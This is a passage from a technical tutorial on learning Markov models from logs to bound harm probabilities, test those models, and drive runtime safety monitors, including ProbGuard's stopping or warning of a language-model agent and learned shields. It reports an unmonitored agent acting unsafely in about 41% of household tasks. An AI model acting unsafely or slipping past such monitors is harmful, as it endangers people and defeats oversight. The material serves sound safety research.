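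For the cart, suppose an analyst uses Hoeffding intervals and divides δ among all 32 combinations of state, action and next state, a division that *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* still used in 2026. The upper limits are then 25.4% for meeting somebody and 54.6% for a collision after slowing down, so the limit on the probability of harm is 15.7%. The two one-sided binomial limits gave 7.1% from the same log, with the same 95% guarantee. The cruder method would need about 70 safe encounters with "slow" in the log, instead of 12, to reach 7.1%.

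*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also solves an interval MDP, but with "linearly updating" intervals. The analyst chooses a starting interval for each transition and gives it the weight of some number of imaginary visits. With a starting interval of 0–100% and a weight of 10, k collisions in N visits give an interval from

k / (N + 10) to (k + 10) / (N + 10).

After the 12 safe encounters, the interval is 0–45%. It then narrows in proportion to 1/N, while the typical error of an estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so the interval eventually becomes too narrow. After 10,000 visits to a state with a true risk of 10%, the interval is 0.1 percentage points wide but the typical error is 0.3 points, so the interval contains the true risk in only about one log in seven. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that this way of updating rules out a PAC guarantee.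 These intervals can still be useful for finding a cautious policy quickly, but a safety argument should not present them as confidence limits.

### Markov chains and the conditioning number

An analyst who only wants the harm probability under the behaviour policy can use a much simpler bound. According to Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, the monitoring system ProbGuard relies on bounds that Bazille and colleagues proved for Markov chains in 2020. One applies to the probability that a system fails before it returns to its starting state. For this probability, a chain learned by counting transitions gives exactly the proportion of recorded runs that ended in failure.

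The cart's log shows why. Ignoring the actions, the cart went from "clear" to "near" in 244 of 1,221 cases and from "near" to "collision" in 23 of 244. The learned harm probability is

(23/1,221) / (1 − 221/1,221) = 23/1,000,

and 23 of the 1,000 runs did end in a collision. An ordinary binomial interval for 23 in 1,000 therefore applies to the model's answer as well, and gives 1.5–3.4%. The number of states makes no difference, nor does the accuracy of any single transition. But the bound covers only this one probability under the old mixture of drivers, so it can't replace the interval MDP when the policy changes.

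Bazille and colleagues also proved a bound that covers many properties at once, using computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for statements about a system's possible futures. Each probability they consider in a Markov chain is the probability that the system stays within one set of states until it reaches another. Avoiding harm and reaching the goal safely both fit this pattern.

For one such target, call a state open if the system has not reached the target but still could. Choose a number of steps ℓ, and let C be the lowest probability, over all open states, of leaving the open states within ℓ steps. If every transition distribution is within ε of the true one in total variation, the error in the probability of ever reaching the target is at most

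ℓ · ε / C.

The reasoning is similar to that of the simulation lemma. In each block of ℓ steps, the model and the system diverge with probability at most ℓε. Each block decides the outcome with probability at least C, so a run needs at most 1/C blocks on average. Bazille and colleagues use the summed error in place of ε, which makes their bound looser by a factor of two. Their proof requires the analyst to know which transitions are possible, because wrongly setting a transition's probability to zero can make the target unreachable in the model.

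The conditioning number is the largest value of ℓ/C over all targets. It limits how much the model can magnify small errors, and the number of visits needed grows with its square. For the cart that always slows down, with "collision" as the target and ℓ = 2, C is 0.804 and ℓ/C is 2.5. An error of one percentage point in the transition probabilities therefore shifts the harm probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, over unlimited time. Keeping the error in the harm probability within one percentage point takes about 114,000 visits to each state, compared with 184 million under the simulation lemma with 100 steps.

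The ratio can be very large in a system that changes slowly. If a recorder stores the cart's state ten times a second, a cart near a person might stay where it is from one record to the next with probability 99.8%, get past with probability 0.1% and get stuck with probability 0.1%. It then gets stuck in half of all encounters. If a model's probabilities are 0.15% for getting past and 0.05% for getting stuck, each is off by only 0.05 percentage points, but the model predicts that the cart gets stuck in a quarter of encounters instead of half. The bound equals this error, since ℓ = 1 and C = 0.002 give 0.0005/0.002 = 0.25.

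In this case, the analyst can avoid the problem by storing only changes of state. Each change then leads to either outcome with probability 0.5, and C is 1. Two million records contain about 4,000 such changes, enough to estimate this probability to within about 1.6 percentage points. This works for harm over unlimited time, but not if the number of steps matters or if the system keeps moving among several states.

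Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured conditioning numbers between 1 and 481 in models of household tasks. In models of driving, where the car stayed in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, the conditioning numbers were between 10 million and 100 million. Numbers that large make the CTL bound useless in practice, so Wang and colleagues used the bound for a single property for driving instead.

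Slow change also makes a log less informative. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, show that the length of a single recording needed to learn a chain depends on how often the chain visits its rarest state and on its spectral gap, which measures how quickly the effect of its starting state fades. Banerjee and colleagues find a similar relationship for systems with actions and use it to derive how much data is needed to evaluate a fixed policy.

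Bazille and colleagues found that covering all of CTL took about four to seven times as many observations as covering a single property, except in a system with very rare states, where it took far more. They also repeated the single-property test 1,000 times on each of two small chains. The error stayed within its limit 999 times on one chain and 995 times on the other, while the guarantee required 950. Meggendorfer and colleagues could not trace the derivation of the sample-size formula used in this work, and they question whether it is correct. An analyst can use a binomial interval instead without changing the rest of the argument.

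### Why no bound covers every property

Mao and colleagues state their convergence results in linear temporal logic, which can describe patterns of any length along a run. They use the example of a coin to show why no amount of data makes a learned model accurate for all such patterns at once.

Suppose the true system is a fair coin, and a learned model gives heads a probability of 51%. Consider the statement "at least 50.5% of the first k tosses are heads". A formula can express this for any fixed k by listing every qualifying sequence. For k = 40,000, the statement has a probability of about 2% under the fair coin and 98% under the model. As k grows, these probabilities approach 0% and 100%.

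A more accurate model has the same problem over longer sequences of tosses. If the learned probability of heads is 50.1%, the analogous statement needs 4 million tosses instead of 40,000, but it still distinguishes the model from the coin. Bazille and colleagues proved, by adapting an earlier result on distances between Markov chains, that no learning method can guarantee a fixed accuracy for every formula in the logic. The guarantee of Mao and colleagues therefore holds for each property separately, and no single sample size is enough for all properties.

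CTL avoids this problem because, for a chain with finitely many states, its properties reduce to finitely many pairs of state sets. The analyst can also bound the error for a safety requirement specified in advance. If the requirement needs a countdown or some other finite memory, the analyst adds that memory to the states and bounds the error in the enlarged model. But a bound computed for one requirement does not cover a longer one specified later.

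### Adding the abstraction error

All these bounds assume that each state has a single true distribution over next states. This assumption fails when a state groups together situations with different risks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their PAC guarantee covers estimation error but not the error from an inadequate abstraction. To account for the error from abstraction, the analyst needs another number, α.

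Let α be the largest total variation distance between the distribution in any real situation within a group and the average that the log estimates. The estimate is within ε of that average, so it is within ε + α of the distribution in every situation. The simulation lemma then gives

error within H steps ≤ H · (ε + α)

for any policy that chooses its actions by group. More data shrinks ε but leaves α unchanged.

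In an interval MDP, the analyst can widen each interval by α at both ends. Robust value iteration already allows different probabilities on each visit, so the result remains valid even if the hidden situation changes between encounters. It also remains valid if a new policy reaches dangerous situations more often than the old drivers did, because the widened interval covers each situation separately.

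Suppose an engineer is confident that no hidden circumstance raises the collision risk of "slow" by more than five points above the average in the log. With the 0.2 taken as exact, the 95% upper limits on the harm probability are:

| Visits to "near, slow" | Collisions | α = 0 | α = 1 point | α = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 5.2% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

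With 12 visits, α hardly matters, but with 100,000 it accounts for nearly all the remaining uncertainty, so collecting more traces of the same kind would be a waste of effort.

Justifying α is difficult. If the log has no record of the hidden situation, it can't limit α, so the limit has to come from elsewhere. For example, braking distances and speed limits might show that no encounter can be much worse than the average. If the raw log contains the variable that the abstraction dropped, the analyst can split the group by that variable and estimate each risk separately, with an interval for each. In the warehouse with packing benches, this would show that the average risk of 10% combines risks of 0% and 20%, so α is at least 10 percentage points there. Either way, the assumption has to hold for every situation the new policy can reach, including ones the old drivers never entered.

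For states learned by merging, the log can help bound the error from a wrong merge. In the busier warehouse, the algorithm merged first encounters, which had 10 collisions in 100 uses of "go", with second encounters, which had one in 50. The merged count of 11 in 150 gives a 95% interval of 3.7–12.7%, while the separate counts give 4.9–17.6% and 0.05–10.6%. Using the whole range from 0.05% to 17.6% for the merged state protects against a wrong merge but gives a looser limit when the merge was right. For this protection to hold, the two separate intervals must split the 5% failure probability between them, which widens the range slightly. This method requires every history to lead to a single state, so it can't detect differences between situations with the same recorded history.

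Confounding needs a separate allowance. If the old drivers reacted to something missing from the log, even the average is wrong for a new policy, and the analyst must first widen the interval by the factors that follow from an assumed Γ. Each allowance depends on a judgement about the system that more data cannot replace, so an analyst who states a harm limit should also report the values of α and Γ used to calculate it.

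## Testing a learned model before relying on it

Every bound on the harm probability depends on assumptions, for example that the model has suitable states and that the system still behaves as it did in the log. Testing the model on traces not used for learning can expose some false assumptions. It cannot check the model's predictions for an action that nobody took, because these traces contain no examples of that action either.

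### Hold out whole traces

Before learning a model, the analyst sets aside some of the traces for testing, perhaps a fifth. The split has to be by trace and not by step, because the steps of one run resemble each other. If a recorder stores the cart's position and speed ten times a second, a three-second encounter gives 30 nearly identical records. Holding out a random fifth of all records would put about 24 of these 30 in the training data and 6 in the test data. A model that merely memorised the encounter would predict those 6 very well. If runs from the same shift also resemble each other, the analyst should hold out whole shifts.

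Held-out traces expose overfitting. If the model gives them a much lower probability per step than the training traces, it probably has too many states for the data. The analyst should also list every held-out transition to which the model gives probability zero, since each one happened even though the model treats it as impossible. But held-out traces can't reveal a fault that affects the whole log. For example, if the company deleted its accident files, they are missing from both the training and the held-out traces.

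Holding out a fifth of a 1,000-trace log leaves only about five collisions to test on, so a single split wastes scarce evidence. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, divide the recorded runs into three groups, fit their predictors on two and test on the third, then rotate the groups so that every run is used for testing once. An analyst who redefines the model's states after seeing test results needs fresh traces for the next test.

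### Does the past still help to predict?

If the states are right, earlier states and actions don't help to predict the next state once the current state and action are known. An analyst can check this by comparing the model with one that has more memory, using a likelihood-ratio test. The model with more memory always fits the training data at least as well, because it includes the simpler model as a special case (*Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models*, 2014). The test shows whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (Anderson and Goodman, 1957) relates such tests to the chi-square tests used for tables of counts.

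Suppose people learn from their first encounter with the cart, so that the collision risk of "go" falls from 10% to 2%, but a merging algorithm has produced a single "near" state. The drivers always choose "go", and 4,000 held-out traces give these counts:

| Encounter in the run | Collisions | Safe | Collisions expected if the risk is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 80 | 720 | 68.6 |
| later | 4 | 176 | 15.4 |

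The expected numbers come from applying the overall risk, 84/980 or 8.6%, to both rows. With O for an observed count and E for the expected one, the test statistic is

G = 2 · Σ O · ln(O / E),

summed over all four outcomes, including the safe ones. Here G is 14.8. If the past made no difference, G would approximately follow a chi-square distribution. A table with r rows and c columns has (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom, which is 1 here, and G would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of logs. It would reach 14.8 in fewer than one log in 8,000.

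With a quarter of the data (20 collisions in 200 first encounters and 1 in 45 later ones), G is 3.7 and the model narrowly passes. The chi-square approximation is also doubtful for such small counts. *Exact test for Markov order* (2013) avoids the approximation by generating other sequences with the same first and last symbols and the same transition counts, then comparing their statistics with the observed sequence's. For a two-by-two table, Fisher's exact test is simpler.

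The amount of history included in the test also matters. The state before "near" is always "clear", so a table of encounters grouped by previous state has only one row and no degrees of freedom. The analyst has to look further back to find out whether the cart has met somebody before. Stopping as soon as one extra step of memory makes no difference can therefore miss an effect of earlier encounters.

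Earlier actions can reveal a hidden factor. In the warehouse where drivers slow down mostly on wet floors, suppose the floor stays wet or dry for a whole run. An earlier "slow" is then a sign of a wet floor. In the second encounter, "go" leads to a collision about 11% of the time if the driver slowed down in the first, and about 2% of the time if not. The test can detect this difference. If the floor instead changes at random between encounters, the earlier action gives no information about the current floor, and the model passes the test even though it is confounded.

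Raw measurements rarely repeat exactly, so Shi and colleagues replace the count table with two machine-learning predictors. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the previous state and action from the current ones. Under the Markov property, the errors of the two predictors should be uncorrelated. They applied the test to eight weeks of hourly data from six people with diabetes, with blood glucose, meals and exercise as the state and insulin as the action. The p-values were 0, 0 and 0.001 when the state included one, two and three hours of measurements, and 0.068 when it included four. They chose four hours, though 0.068 is only weak evidence that earlier measurements don't matter.

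The same test can miss a hidden state. Shi and colleagues tried it on a simulated game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a listener hears the correct side 70% of the time. The observations are not Markov, because every past sound carries information about where the tiger is. At the 10% significance level, the test detected this in well over half of the simulations for almost all settings, but by no means always.

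### Events that take several steps

A model can have the right average risk for each step and still combine the steps wrongly. To check this, the analyst calculates how often longer sequences should occur and counts them in the held-out traces. For the merged model above, with a collision risk of 8.6%, the numbers are:

| Event in 4,000 runs | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| a collision at any point | 84 | 84 |
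| a collision at the first encounter | 69 | 80 |
| a safe encounter, then a collision | 15 | 4 |

The collision totals agree, as they can even with a crude grouping, but the last row shows the model's error. If the model were right, the probability of four or fewer such runs would be below 0.1%. Other useful features to check include the number of encounters in a run, whether harm comes early or late, and what happens after a near miss.

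These predictions also depend on a model of the drivers. If drivers slow down more often after a fright, predictions that assume fixed habits will be wrong even if the MDP is perfect. The analyst can avoid this by using the actions in the log, adding up the model's collision probabilities for those actions across all recorded visits and comparing the total with the number of collisions.

The check is weak for very rare sequences. If a model predicts 0.1 occurrences in the test data and there are none, this hardly distinguishes it from a model that predicts 0.01.

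### Other drivers and other policies

Held-out traces from the same drivers can't reveal a fault that appears only when the policy changes. In the warehouse with packing benches, a model that leaves out the cart's route assigns "go" a 10% collision risk, the average under the old drivers, and passes all the checks described so far. Under the new controller, 90% of encounters happen at the benches, and 100 uses of "go" would lead to about 18 collisions. The model predicts 10, and if it were correct, there would be only about a 1% chance of 18 or more.

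An analyst with only a log cannot run the new controller, and a test that causes 18 collisions would be unacceptable anyway. But the log may contain several policies, one for each driver. The analyst can learn a model from all drivers except one, compare its predictions with the outcomes of that driver's actions, and repeat this for each driver. Drivers with unusual habits provide the most useful tests. In the warehouse with the wet floor, for example, the model predicts a 9.1% collision risk for "slow", but a driver who always slows down has a risk of only 5.5%.

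This check can expose confounding as well as a bad grouping, but it misses the confounding if all drivers react to the hidden factor in the same way. Passing the check supports the model only for policies similar to those in the test.

### Looking for drift

A system can also change while the log is being recorded. Suppose the cart's brakes wear out over a year:

| Quarter | Uses of "go" near a person | Collisions | Rate |
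|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| 2 | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| 3 | 250 | 30 | 12% |
| 4 | 250 | 35 | 14% |

A model learned from the whole year estimates the collision risk at 10%. This agrees with traces held out at random from the same year, which also average about 10%. But a model learned from the first three quarters and tested on the last predicts 22 collisions, when there were 35.

The G statistic can also test whether a rate changed between periods. According to *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences* (2012), comparing N samples with k possible outcomes gives (N − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom. The four quarters, with two possible outcomes, give 3 degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 7.8. G is 11.4, so the rate probably changed. At the latest rate, always choosing "go" has a 3.4% probability of harm instead of 2.4%.

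The analyst should compare each action in each state, because the total number of accidents can hide drift. If the brakes get worse while drivers become more careful, the total may stay the same. A new policy without the extra care would then be more dangerous than the old accident record suggests.

Drift in the transition probabilities can also make a process seem to depend on its history, because earlier events in a long recording may indicate which period the current event comes from. The test by Shi and colleagues assumes that these probabilities don't change, so a rejection does not by itself show that the states need to include more history. Tests on a log also can't detect changes that happen after the log ends.

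### Why a high likelihood is weak evidence

A learned model's fit can be summarised with one score, the probability that the model gives to the test data. In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) learned models of three sensors in a water treatment plant and scored them this way on 7,000 observations from another day. The geometric mean probability per observation was over 0.97 for two sensors and 0.99 for the third.

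Those scores are less impressive than they look, because the readings rarely change. If a reading changes in 0.3% of records, a model that always gives a change a 0.3% probability scores 0.98, even though it can't predict when a change will come.

Rare harm has even less effect on the score. If an event has probability p and the model puts it at q, the expected loss in log-likelihood per visit is

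p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For a true collision risk of 0.001 and an estimate of 0.0001, this is 0.0023 − 0.0009, or 0.0014 nats (the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms). Estimating the cart's chance of meeting somebody at 22% when it is 20% gives 0.0012 nats, nearly as much. Yet this mistake raises the estimated harm probability by only 13%, while the wrong collision risk makes it ten times too low.

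Over 10,000 encounters, the wrong collision risk worsens the model's score by 14 nats. The same log contains about 50,000 departures from "clear", and chance variation in whether the cart meets somebody contributes about 25,000 nats to the score even under a perfect model. With a small test set, the wrong model will usually score better than the true one. In 200 encounters, for example, there is an 82% chance of no collision, in which case the model with the lower collision risk gets the higher likelihood.

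Counting collisions directly is far more informative than the overall likelihood. In 10,000 encounters, the wrong model predicts one collision, but about ten will occur. The analyst should therefore check transitions into unsafe states separately and use the overall likelihood mainly to test for overfitting.

### Comparing the model with direct estimates

Computing the proportion of recorded runs that ended in harm is the simplest form of statistical model checking. It requires no Markov assumption, because each run counts as one outcome, whatever states or memory produced it. The runs only have to be complete and independent.

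The estimate applies only to the behaviour policy and to events that a finite run can show. A recording that stops while the cart is still moving does not show whether the cart would eventually have collided. The recorded proportion is still a useful check on the model's harm probability under the behaviour policy. If that probability lies far outside the binomial interval for the proportion, the cause may be a programming error, a wrong label or too much smoothing. Agreement is only weak evidence that the model is correct, because counting transitions can reproduce the proportion automatically.

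In *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared learned MDPs with direct estimates on their slot machines with 103 and 161 states. They used 61 properties, such as the highest probability of winning a given prize under any policy. They made the direct estimates by turning the counts in the prefix tree into probabilities without merging any nodes. These estimates require no Markov assumption, but many histories in the tree have very few observations.

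They first counted serious errors, where a method returned a probability of exactly 0 or 1 and the true value was something else:

| Symbols recorded | 103 states: tree / learned model | 161 states: tree / learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 12 / 4 | 14 / 8 |
| 40,000 | 9 / 0 | 11 / 0 |
| 160,000 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| 320,000 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 / 0 | too slow to compute |

Learning helped most with rare events. For six properties with true probabilities between 0.002 and 0.03, the tree often returned zero, while the learned models came close to the true values. Merging combined evidence from similar histories, so a model could give a positive probability to a sequence that never occurred in the log.

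The same smoothing sometimes made the answers worse. For one property of the larger machine, the tree gave the correct maximum probability of 1, but the learned models gave 0.95 to 0.99 even with a lot of data. On the smaller machine, it gave some impossible events probabilities of 0.001 to 0.01. In a safety analysis, such errors can cause false alarms, which are usually less harmful than giving a possible event a probability of zero.

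Accuracy also depended on how much the algorithm merged. With a million symbols from the smaller machine, the average error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.012 for the tree and 0.0048 for a learned model with 133 states. A model with only 80 states had a slightly higher error than the tree, 0.013, but the tree's average left out two properties with infinite error. Mao and colleagues found no clear winner in accuracy on the slot machines.

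Checking all 61 properties took several hours on the largest trees but a few seconds on the learned models. Part of this gap arises because the software handles large trees badly. Mao and colleagues estimate that learning a model takes about as long as one run of statistical model checking, so learning saves time when the model is then used to check further properties.

Wang and colleagues gave learning and statistical model checking the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and found statistical model checking significantly more accurate on their benchmark systems. Learning worked well when the true system had few states. In a protocol for electing a leader among several computers, the true probability of success jumps as more rounds are allowed, but the learned models gave a smooth curve and were badly wrong for three to five rounds. For another protocol with very rare events,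 the learned models gave a probability of zero, though Wang and colleagues note that random sampling has the same weakness.

The comparison used Markov chains without actions, and statistical model checking could sample new runs in the time available, which isn't possible for an analyst with only an old log. For the behaviour policy, it still makes sense to prefer the direct estimate when there are enough complete runs, and to use the model for questions that can't be answered from those runs.

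### What a failed check suggests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits training traces much better than held-out ones | too many states for the data | merge more states or collect more traces |
| A held-out trace contains an "impossible" transition | the learner treated unseen as impossible | restore the transition and give it an interval |
| An earlier state or action helps to predict the next state | missing memory, a persistent hidden factor or drift | compare periods first, then add the missing history or variable to the state |
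| Single steps match but longer sequences don't | a wrong merge, or drivers whose habits depend on the past | repeat the check with the recorded actions; if it still fails, split the state |
| Predictions fail for one driver or policy | a group that mixes different risks, or confounding | record the missing variable, or widen the intervals |
| Rates differ between periods | wear, repairs, new rules or changes in how people behave | use data from after the change, or learn a model for each period |
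| The model disagrees with the proportion of runs that ended in harm | a wrong label, lost endings, heavy smoothing or a programming error | trace some harmful runs through the model by hand |
| Every check passes, but the test data contain almost no harm | too little evidence to detect a fault | report the upper limit on the risk and collect more data |

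## Making safety decisions with a learned model

A tested model with error bounds gives a range for the harm probability. To decide whether the system may run, somebody also has to set a tolerated level, the highest harm probability they will accept. They should set it before anyone sees the range, because it is tempting to raise the tolerated level when a favoured system slightly exceeds it.

### Three verdicts

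Let L and U be the lower and upper bounds on the harm probability. The rule is:

- If U is at or below the tolerated level, the system is acceptable.
- If L is above the tolerated level, the system is unacceptable.
- Otherwise, the log leaves the matter undecided.

If both bounds hold at once with probability at least 95%, the rule gives a wrong "acceptable" or "unacceptable" verdict for at most 5% of logs.

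Suppose the warehouse tolerates a harm probability of 1% per run. The log of 1,000 traces gives the following ranges when three two-sided binomial intervals share the 5% failure probability:

| Question | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if drivers always choose "go"? | 1.2% | 4.4% | unacceptable |
| What if they always slow down? | 0% | 8.9% | undecided |
| What is the worst that any driver can do? | 1.2% | 8.9% | unacceptable |
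| What is the best that any controller can do? | 0% | 4.4% | undecided |

An analyst who compared only the upper bounds would choose "go", because its upper bound is 4.4% and that of "slow" is 8.9%. But the lower bounds rule out "go". "Slow" stays undecided even if the analyst treats the 0.2 chance of meeting somebody as exact, which lowers its upper bound to 5.2%.

"Undecided" means that the log isn't enough to judge whether an action is safe, so it isn't a weak form of approval. If the cart has to run in the meantime, slowing down is the sensible choice, since "go" has already failed and an argument from braking distances suggests that "slow" is no more dangerous than "go". That argument also puts an upper bound of 4.4% on the harm probability of "slow", but that bound is still too high for a verdict of "acceptable".

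### How much data would settle it

With the 0.2 held fixed, and p for the upper limit on the collision risk of "slow", the cart passes if

0.2p / (0.8 + 0.2p) ≤ 0.01,

which means p ≤ 4.04%. After n visits without a collision, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and this first falls to 4.04% at n = 73. The old drivers slowed down 12 times per 1,000 traces, so 73 visits take about 6,000 traces. Estimating the 0.2 from the same log raises the number of visits only to a little over 80.

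The cart deserves to pass, since its true harm probability is 0.50%. But at the true collision rate of 2%, the chance of 73 visits without a collision is 0.98⁷³, or 23%. An analyst who plans for more visits can tolerate some collisions:

| Visits planned | Most collisions allowed | Chance that the cart passes | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 0 | 23% | 6,100 |
| 116 | 1 | 32% | 9,700 |
| 154 | 2 | 40% | 12,800 |
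| 190 | 3 | 47% | 15,800 |
| about 450 | 11 | 80% | 37,000 |

These figures assume that the analyst fixes the number of visits in advance. An analyst who wants to be able to stop at any time can use a confidence sequence based on add-one estimates, but then needs 202 visits without a collision to reach the same conclusion.

If the drivers always slowed down, collecting 450 encounters would take about 1,800 runs instead of 37,000. Having them do this means the learning is no longer purely passive, but they only need to be more careful than before.

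### Predicting danger while a system runs

ProbGuard, a monitor by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, makes a similar decision each time it checks the running system. It finds the current abstract state in the Markov chain it learned from old traces and looks up the probability that the system will stay safe. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes.

For example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes if the agent is about to leave and the chain gives a 0.86 probability of staying safe. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt with the rule, the current state and the risky transition. The agent then chooses its next action again.

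This rule compares a single estimate with the threshold, so it has only two possible results, however uncertain the estimate is. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces. If 15 of 30 runs end in a violation, the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.69. The thresholds in their driving experiments ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the interval covers almost the whole range. Estimates for states that only a few traces reached are even less certain.

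The driving experiments used Apollo, an open-source system for self-driving cars, in a simulator. The table shows how many seconds before a violation the warning came, on average:

| Rule that the car broke | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| stop at a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| stop at a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
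| stop at a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| no collision, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| no collision, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| give way in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

ProbGuard warned before every violation. But at θ = 0.7, which produced the longest warnings, it also raised an alarm in every safe run. Its alarms at that setting therefore cannot distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones, so the 38.66 seconds of warning are of little use.

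The results at θ = 0.3 are more useful. In four of the seven scenarios, the warning came at least six seconds before the violation, with no false alarms. In the other three, it came less than a second before. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless, because one check takes about 0.1 seconds and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest checking only about every half second. They don't report how many safe runs they used to measure false alarms. Zero false alarms in 60 safe runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5%, and zero in six runs with a rate of up to 39%.

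They compared these times with REDriver, an older monitor that measures how close variables such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. At its two less strict settings, REDriver gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios. The comparison doesn't include REDriver's false alarms, so it cannot show which monitor is better at the same false-alarm rate.

### Stopping an agent or warning it

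In the household experiments, a small language model carried out simulated tasks. Without a monitor, it behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of tasks. The last two columns below compare each setting with that baseline.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe outcomes left | Completions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% | 100% | 100% |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 72% | 82% |
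| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 53% | 69% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13% | 34% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 6% | 18% |
| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 35% | 80% |

A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce unsafe outcomes and completions by the same proportion. ProbGuard did better at every threshold, though at θ = 0.3 the difference was small. At that threshold, warning the agent and stopping it both kept about 80% of completions, but warnings left half as many unsafe outcomes.

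These experiments are evidence that the chains were useful for choosing when to intervene in these tasks. They don't show that the predicted probabilities were accurate, because a monitor can work well with badly wrong probabilities if it ranks dangerous states as riskier than safe ones.

Thirty traces are too few for the mathematical bounds on accuracy to apply. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a single driving property requires 185 to 1,016 traces. The guarantee that covers many properties at once requires 530 to 100,000 traces in the household tasks, depending mainly on the conditioning number.

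Even a log of that size would not be enough to show that the probability of a violation is below 1%. If the estimate were zero, an error of 0.1 would still allow a true value of 10%. An analyst who only wanted to show that the unmonitored system violates a rule in less than 1% of runs would do better to count complete runs, because 299 runs without a violation are enough at 95% confidence.

### When interventions change the behaviour

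The chain describes how the system behaves when nobody intervenes. It is therefore suitable for deciding when to make the first intervention, because until then the monitored system behaves as it did in the log. After that, its behavior depends on the intervention.

Stopping the system at the first alarm is the simplest case to analyze. If a stopped system is safe, harm can occur only before that alarm. The analyst can turn every state that triggers an alarm into a safe final state, then calculate the probability of reaching harm in the modified chain. The analyst can also estimate this probability directly by replaying the monitor on old held-out traces and counting the runs that ended in harm before any alarm.

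In the chain learned from the log, a cart in state "near" has an 88.5% probability of staying safe. A monitor with θ = 0.9 would therefore stop the cart whenever it came near somebody. The model predicts no collisions with this monitor, but only the 80% of runs without an encounter would end in a delivery, compared with 97.7% in the log. The prediction also relies on a stationary cart being harmless, which would be a poor assumption for a car that stops on a motorway.

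If the monitor warns or steers the system instead, the chain cannot predict what follows, because the old traces contain no warnings and so don't show how an agent reacts to one. A warning may also stay in the agent's prompt and affect its later choices. The model then needs a predicate for whether the agent has been warned, since otherwise it could assign warned and unwarned agents to the same state.

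Checking the predictions also becomes harder after deployment. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm and slows the cart down, and no collision follows. The intervention may have prevented a collision, or the alarm may have been false. The log contains only the outcome with the intervention, so an analyst who counts every alarm without a collision as false will underestimate the monitor's accuracy.

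Relearning the chain from the new traces can make matters worse. Suppose the cart's monitor responds to alarms by making the cart slow down:

1. The old chain gives an 88.5% probability of staying safe from "near". This is below 90%, so the monitor slows the cart down at every encounter.
2. The new traces contain far fewer collisions. A chain learned from a long log of them gives a 97.5% probability of staying safe from "near".
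3. This is above 90%, so the monitor stops intervening. The drivers return to their old habits and the harm probability rises from 0.5% to about 2.3%.

The new chain is accurate for the monitored cart, but it is a mistake to use it to predict what the cart would do without the monitor. ProbGuard avoids this loop because it doesn't update its chain during deployment, but its chain can become outdated if the system changes.

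An MDP solves the problem if the log records each intervention as an action. The new traces then improve the estimate for "slow" and leave the old estimate for "go" unchanged. The analyst can also compute the harm probability of the monitored system by treating the monitor as part of the policy. But if the monitor always prevents "go", the traces contain no new evidence about it, so the analyst can't tell from them whether worn brakes have made it more dangerous.

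### Blocking actions with a learned MDP

A shield is a program that prevents another program from taking actions that are too risky. It needs an MDP to compare the actions available in the current state. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learned that MDP from the traces of the program they wanted to protect.

The protected program was a reinforcement learner that had to cross a grid without falling into pits. On some tiles, it could slip in a direction it hadn't chosen. Training repeated three steps:

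1. The learner explores for 1,000 episodes, choosing only among the actions that the current shield allows. At the beginning, the shield allows everything.
2. IOAlergia learns an MDP from all traces so far. The labels contain only the type of ground and the directions of any adjacent pits, not the learner's position.
3. A model checker calculates the highest probability of avoiding a pit for two steps after each action. The new shield blocks an action if this probability is less than 0.95 times the probability for the best action.

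To find the current state during a run, the program follows the same actions and labels in the learned MDP.

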